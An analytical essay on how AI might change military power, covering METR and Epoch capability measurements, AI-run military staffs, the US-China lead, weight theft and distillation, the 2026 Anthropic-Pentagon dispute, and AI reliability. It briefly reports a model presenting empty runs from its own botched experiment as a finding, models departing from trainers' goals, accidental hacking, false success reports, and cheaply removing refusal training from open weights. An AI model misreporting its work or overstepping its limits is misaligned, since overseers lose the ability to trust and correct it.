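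## Could AI do the organizational work itself?

The blitzkrieg model assumes that people have to do the organizing and that few armed forces do it well. Unlike a tank, AI can already do some of this work, such as drafting manuals, planning operations and programming simulators, though often not to a professional standard. If it became good at all of this, a country could get a new technology and much of the ability to use it at the same time, and the two models would be hard to tell apart. For now, AI can take over a growing share of the desk work, but changing an armed force also takes authority and a lot of practice with real equipment.

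If AI could do organizational work, an army could buy or download some of what adoption-capacity theory calls organizational capital. The country with the best AI might reorganize first, but if good models were widely available, badly organized armies might gain the most. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI raised the performance of below-average workers by 43 percent and that of above-average workers by 17 percent. The study was of individuals, though, and the French army's trouble in 1940 was mostly in how its units worked together.

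### How much work can AI finish alone?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the second half of 2028.

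These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve dealing with other people and can't be scored automatically. METR also doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks. A commander would care more about that figure than about the length of task a model completes half the time.

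The exact horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research, he found that the tasks it handled with an 80 percent success rate were 33 to 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's trend.

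METR has also started to test judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

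The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video production. Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reports that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth more than $140,000. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, though the lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew (2025) that things "could look very different in five years."

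Six months after the launch, the best score was still below 5 percent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. About a year after the launch, in November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model. The projects average about 25 hours of human work, so this result is roughly in line with METR's figure of 27 hours, unless a few very long projects raise the average.

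Epoch AI, a research group, ran the test most like the work of a military staff. It gave models tasks its employees regularly do, such as planning a research project, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of those employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result. One model ran an experiment on other models and left them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs came back empty. It presented the empty runs as an important finding.

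A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The result slightly overstates the models' failure, because Epoch had already dropped a simple charting task that AI now usually gets right. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that needs judgment. That pattern matters for armies because the French army in 1940 already had enough people who could do well-defined work.

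### Six kinds of work

Armed forces have absorbed inventions through roughly six kinds of work. The division of labor below is a rough judgment, and the third column is speculative.

| Work | What AI does now | What it might do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Suggests uses, but chooses badly among them | Find ways of fighting that nobody has tried | Betting a budget and careers on one of them |
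| Experiment | Writes simulations and analyzes data, with some bad errors | Run thousands of simulated trials before each real one | Flying, sailing and firing the real equipment |
| Doctrine | Drafts and summarizes manuals | Revise them weekly from every unit's reports | Approving them and getting units to follow them |
| Training | Plays the enemy, writes scenarios | Give every soldier a personal instructor | Hours of practice, and trust within a unit |
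| Supply | Tracks readiness, forecasts needs | Replan a whole supply network every hour | Making shells, loading ships, driving trucks |
| Command | Suggests targets, drafts orders | Handle most routine decisions in a battle | Legal authority and responsibility |

Some past delays came from desk work. AI could now do in days all the reading that Seeckt's committees did on the First World War. CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* describes a permanent model that would gather lessons from schools and operations and share them with every unit down to the squad. But an army would still decide which lessons to record, and a model that learned only from the victories the French chose to study would probably have recommended the French doctrine of methodical battle.

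Other delays had little to do with desk work. AI could have drafted the French manual for large armored units in an afternoon, but the manual was late because the army's leaders hadn't wanted such units. German supply officers doubted the plan for invading the Soviet Union, but the army invaded anyway. Fighter Command had to fly practice interceptions and SAC had to fly scored bombing runs, and planning could not replace either.

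Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, can be used to estimate how much time AI would save by speeding up only the desk work in a reform. Suppose desk work takes up half of a six-year naval reform, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The reform then takes 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 years. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below three. If desk work were 80 percent of the total, the same tenfold speedup would cut the reform to about 1.7 years. The time saved therefore depends more on the share of desk work than on how capable the AI is, and nobody has measured that share.

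Autonomous weapons would reduce the amount of training an air force has to do. Each human pilot has to learn a maneuver individually, but once one self-flying drone has learned it, a software update can give it to the whole fleet overnight. The air force would still need to train the people who launch, repair and rearm the drones.

### AI on the staff

A military staff turns a commander's wishes into plans and orders. Most staffs still have separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and so on, an arrangement that Napoleon would recognize. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for CSIS, think this is too slow and propose three smaller staffs built around AI agents:

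- In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its old job but gets its own agent.
- In the Relational Staff, rival teams of agents each write a complete plan, and the commander chooses between them.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a few officers steer planning agents, and other agents check the plans against supplies and likely enemy moves and send back corrections.

Strohmeyer and Jensen tested the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff won each time. However, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the scoring, although experienced officers helped develop and test the options in three workshops. This is weak evidence, particularly since Epoch found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of the study, reports that the Pentagon's AI office paid for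 it. Strohmeyer also works for Scale AI, which sells AI for planning to the armed forces. To their credit, he and Jensen ask for several years of experiments before anyone picks a design.

Silver and colleagues, four American officers writing in a National Defense University journal, find uses for AI in six of the seven steps of the American joint planning process, all except the one in which the commander approves a plan. They think AI could cut planning from days to hours. Experimental software of this kind exists, including COA-GPT, a planner that *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli 2025) examines. But faster planning doesn't necessarily produce better plans.

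Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 are more informative because real officers used the AI. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked fine but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then one objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. In the other exercise, students worked out a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan.

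Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They also conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent, which Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK a year later seems to contradict. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025, and a current one would be less likely to fail to account for resources. But better models might make the deference worse, because an officer who has seen 95 good plans in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

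### Can a new force go around the old one?

Most people who have written about AI staffs expect the institution to be the obstacle. Silver and colleagues think resistance is likely from people such as a staff officer who fears for his job and a general who distrusts anything AI produced and demands the full staff work anyway. They add that the military promotes by time served, so one generation makes most of the decisions. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only a quarter of companies experimenting with AI had got real value from it. *Agentic Warfare*, published by the AI vendor Scale AI, argues that the Pentagon must rethink doctrine, training, staffs and command to exploit AI agents, which suggests that the agents can't do this organizational work themselves.

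AI could also help offices resist change. Every office in the Pentagon could use it to produce charts as impressive as the Polaris program's and well-argued memos on why other offices should change instead.

The alternative is to build a new force around AI from the start and let it outperform the old one. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that between two militaries with AGI, the one that slows down to let people intervene will lose at once. The article still reserves the decision to start a war for people. If this is right, a force with no human staff to protect would have a large advantage, and older forces would have to copy it or lose.

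The 509th, the Special Projects Office and Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are good precedents for going around an institution. The closest thing to an organization built around AI today is probably a frontier developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

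Doubling an organization's speed is a big gain, and the gain may grow. But Anthropic is close to the easiest case, because its work happens largely on computers and its employees build AI, so an army would probably gain less.

The military precedents also had powerful patrons, such as Arnold and Zelensky. AI could have written the proposals for their new units, but it couldn't have given those units aircraft, money or the authority to kill. A government that was losing a war might grant all that to a mostly automated force, but a government at peace would first have to overrule its generals based on simulations.

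A government that succeeded in using AI to do this work would get rid of the people who resist change, and they are often the same people who catch mistakes. For example, officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by reading the original intelligence themselves.

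## How long would a lead in AI last, and who would hold it?

The best public American AI models are probably four to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. A country with a decisive lead in AI might not be sure it had one, or be able to convince anyone else. The models also belong to companies, which may object to how the armed forces use them, and the models don't always behave as their owners intend. This makes being first less valuable than it would be under the nuclear model, though even a few months could matter a lot if AI speeds up its own development.

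### Stealing, imitating, downloading

Stealing an AI model is the most complete way to copy it. A model's weights (its trained parameters) are numbers in a file. A trillion of them, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a phone. Spies could give the Soviet Union plans for a bomb but not the plutonium to build it. A thief who took a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only the chips to run it.

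Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to reproduce much of its ability. Any customer can collect those outputs without breaking in. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation is a major reason why Chinese models have nearly caught up, even though the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. He cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. This comparison understates the cost of copying, because the Stanford team started from Llama itself, which Meta had already trained, and the $600 paid only for teaching it to follow instructions with answers from an OpenAI model.

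Downloading an open-weight model is easier still. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo this with a little more training. They also note that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so governments can share the technology for power stations and withhold the technology for bomb material. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Export controls are unlikely to solve the problem. According to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export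 control*, they have historically worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Since 2023 the average has been seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. The current gap may be smaller. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the four-month figure for the best open-weight models covers only 2026.

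Stanford University's AI Index suggests that the performance gap between the United States and China is much smaller. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. Business Today (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

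The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Top models are rated around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the leader's answers about 56 percent of the time. But two models can write equally good letters and still differ greatly at finding flaws in software. Epoch's estimate in months is probably a better guide to military value.

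Neither measure covers unreleased models, such as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were testing when they found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

### What could a country do with six months?

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models follow the same curve, a four-month gap means American models can complete tasks about twice as long, and a seven-month gap means tasks almost four times as long.

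The gap would matter even more if AI made AI research much faster. A Chinese developer might still be six months behind, but if AI had doubled the pace of research, those six months would include what used to be a year's progress. At ten times the pace, the example Hendrycks and his colleagues give, they would include five years' worth.

The American lead would still last only six months, so its value depends on what the country could finish in that time. The 509th Composite Group, which dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, spent ten months training its crews and moving them overseas. A large intelligence agency could start using a new codebreaking method well within six months, but nobody could build a missile defense that quickly.

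Copying might also become harder when it mattered most, because a rival can't download or distill a model that its developer keeps to itself. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to take advantage of this by placing liaison officers in AI companies and getting exclusive access to breakthroughs before their public release. A rival could still steal the weights but might not have enough chips to run thousands of copies.

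Easy copying is a serious problem for the nuclear model, because a rival no longer has to build its own AI from scratch. It supports the blitzkrieg model, since a country that downloads an AI system still has to train its units to use it. The best defense of the nuclear model is that AI might speed up research so much that a six-month lead would be enough for a decisive military advantage.

### No radioactive dust

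Paper filters detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but Modern War Institute argues that nothing similar would reveal the arrival of superintelligence. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, while AI improves gradually, so people might realize only much later that it had crossed an important line. Even with the evidence from the filters, some senior American officials at first wanted more proof that their country's nuclear monopoly was over.

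This argument is weaker for models on sale, because anyone can test them. Epoch knows more about Chinese AI than American officials knew about Soviet bombs in 1950. It is much harder to find out what a developer does in private. Satellite images can show a new data center, and its electricity use roughly indicates how much computing it does, but not what that computing has achieved.

Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this argument into steps, in which China acts to avoid losing its power and the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. China would have to recognize in time that a project was getting close. If it couldn't, it might attack a harmless project or wait until sabotage was useless.

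The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes the danger of a real gap, but an imagined one could also frighten a government into acting rashly. The Modern War Institute, however, suggests that uncertainty might make countries more cautious about striking first, since they couldn't be confident of success.

A hidden lead is also hard to use in negotiations. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that the United States had a working bomb. If AI gave a country a secret way into an enemy's military networks, using it would be the most convincing proof, but the enemy would then start fixing the vulnerability. The country could therefore have an advantage in war that it couldn't use to win concessions beforehand.

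A lead in AI that is hard to see fits the nuclear model poorly, because in that model everyone soon knows who has the invention and behaves accordingly. It fits the blitzkrieg model better, because leads in organization have always been hard to see. In April 1940 the French could have counted Germany's panzer divisions and still not known how well they would fight.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

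Private companies build American AI, so the American government may not know how far ahead it is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies around the world built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

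The companies also sell their models to the public, as an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons notes. The public had no access to atomic bombs in 1946, but a user linked to Iran could get Claude to write software for tracking American warships.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that a government can also come into conflict with a leading developer in its own country. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous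 warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that they had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If they did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

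Anthropic refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The next day the United States went to war with Iran while Claude was still part of Maven. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

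Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also found that Anthropic has no hidden access to the version the military uses. The company can't directly see what the military does with Claude, and it can enforce its restrictions only through the contract.

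On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The worry is reasonable even if Anthropic can't access the military's systems, because a model's training can cause it to refuse a request. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

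On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

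AFPI, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the Washington case, makes a serious argument that a company can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations." Anthropic replies that it has never objected to a particular operation and that today's AI can't safely handle some uses.

The nuclear model assumes that a government can use whatever its country invents, and private ownership of AI weakens that assumption. In 1948 Truman could refuse to hand the atomic bombs to the armed forces, and he never needed a company's permission to use them. Today the world's best AI model could belong to a company, and the country where it was built could go to war without it.

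The Pentagon's loss was probably limited, because Hegseth could turn to other American developers with similar models, though the military still has to connect and test the replacement. If one developer were far ahead, as the wonder-weapon argument assumes, the government would lose much more in a quarrel with it. The government would then have a strong reason to take control of the company, so the company might not stay private in the case where private ownership mattered most.

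This is less of a problem for the blitzkrieg model, since armies have long bought tanks and radios from private companies. But the model assumes that an army can decide for itself how to use what it buys.

### Will the AI do what its owner wants?

Anthropic and the judges who ruled against it agreed that Claude is unpredictable. Anthropic gave this as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested it was a reason to distrust the supplier, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The California ruling lists as undisputed that such models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. OpenAI's accidental hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026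 is a recent example.

Nuclear weapons were unreliable too. Norstad expected more than half of his bombs to fail, and many early Polaris warheads might not have exploded. Unlike a dud, though, an AI system that goes wrong may keep operating, for example by attacking the wrong network and reporting success.

AI systems are also likely to fail together. If 100 bomber crews each have an independent 50 percent chance of hitting their targets, between 40 and 60 will almost certainly succeed. If 100 drones run the same model and there is a 50 percent chance that the enemy has found a blind spot in it, nearly all may succeed or nearly all may fail. The Modern War Institute warns that an enemy could also feed an AI system false data, and that this might disable the safeguards that keep it under control.

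Testing helps, but it uses up part of the lead. A country that is six months ahead and tests for four months has two months left to use its advantage. To be 95 percent confident that a system goes badly wrong less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without such a failure, and the result applies to war only if war resembles the tests.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a failure would do ten times as much harm as a success would do good. Using the system then makes sense only if it succeeds more than 10 times in 11, or about 91 percent of the time. Being first to use a system that works 80 percent of the time would, on average, do more harm than good, unless its owner could limit it to tasks where mistakes do little harm. A government that fears losing a race may use such a system anyway.

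AI's unreliability weakens the case for the nuclear model, which assumes that an invention is easier to use than to build. But armies already have experience with this problem, because officers also have aims of their own. Guderian, for example, ignored an order to halt on his way to the Channel. Armies manage this with training, promotion and punishment, and the blitzkrieg model implies that the best-organized ones would develop similar methods for AI. However, the German army had years to get to know its officers, while developers release new AI models every few months. Each may have different faults, so an army could finish adapting to one just as the next arrives.

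A country might also want its rival's AI to be more reliable. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its competitors use. Such a technology would probably be harder to share than the locks were, because a method for making AI do what its owner wants would also make it a better weapon. The locks made an accidental explosion less likely without making Soviet bombs more useful in war.
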